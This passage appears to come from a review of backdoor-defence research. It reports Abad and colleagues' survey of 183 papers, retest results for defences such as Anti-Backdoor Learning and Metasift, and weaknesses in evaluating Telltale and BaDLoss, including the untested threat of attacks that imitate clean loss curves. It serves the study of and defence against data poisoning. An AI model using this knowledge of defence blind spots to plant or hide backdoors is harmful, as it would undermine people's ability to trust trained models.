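Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences in November 2025 and found several recurring weaknesses. More than 73% of the defences used the simple image datasets MNIST or CIFAR-10. Most tests used patch or blended-image attacks, and few used clean-label attacks. Most papers did not discuss what happens when a defender applies the method to a clean model.

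About 58% of the defences considered an attacker who knew about the defence, with shares of about 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. The tests were not necessarily demanding, since an attacker can adapt to one part of a defence and leave its main signal alone, as in Telltale's test against hidden features.

By these standards, Telltale's evaluation is broader than most. It includes a clean-label attack, unpoisoned data, a large image dataset, audio and text. BaDLoss has the advantage of being tested against several simultaneous attacks and on ImageNet-1k. But neither evaluation includes an attack designed to imitate clean loss curves, the most direct threat to both methods.

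Abad and colleagues also retested 15 defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1k, using the default settings in the published code. Anti-Backdoor Learning, the low-loss method of Li and colleagues, did badly on CIFAR-100. Averaged over the attacks and networks, its accuracy on clean test data fell sharply as the amount of poison rose:

| Poisoning rate | Accuracy with Anti-Backdoor Learning |
|---|---|
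| 0% | 79.9% |
| 0.5% | 70.0% |
| 1% | 64.0% |
| 5% | 53.1% |
| 20% | 17.9% |

On ImageNet-1k, it was among the defences whose accuracy collapsed. The earlier success on CIFAR-10 still stands, but these results show that a method with settings chosen for one dataset may fail on another. Models trained with Metasift, which selects clean data before training, were only 12.6% accurate on unpoisoned CIFAR-100, yet Metasift was the only tested defence that worked well on ImageNet-1k.

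Results can also vary with the random seed alone. Abad and colleagues repeated one patch-attack experiment ten times for each defence. Accuracy was usually stable, but the attack success rate varied a lot for more than half of the defences. This makes small differences between methods hard to interpret when a study reports only one run.

Detection rates are also uncertain when a test has few poisoned examples. Telltale caught 24 of the 25 Narcissus images. If its true detection rate were 85% and detections were independent, it would catch at least 24 of them about 9% of the time. The false positive rate in the same test is more certain because it was measured on almost 50,000 clean images, although it could change with another network or training run.

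The review is limited to papers from nine conferences and to image experiments, and Abad and colleagues acknowledge that using default settings probably made some defences look worse than they could be. They did not retest BaDLoss or Telltale. Their results give us reason to doubt that published error rates will carry over to new data, but not enough to estimate how much worse either method would perform.
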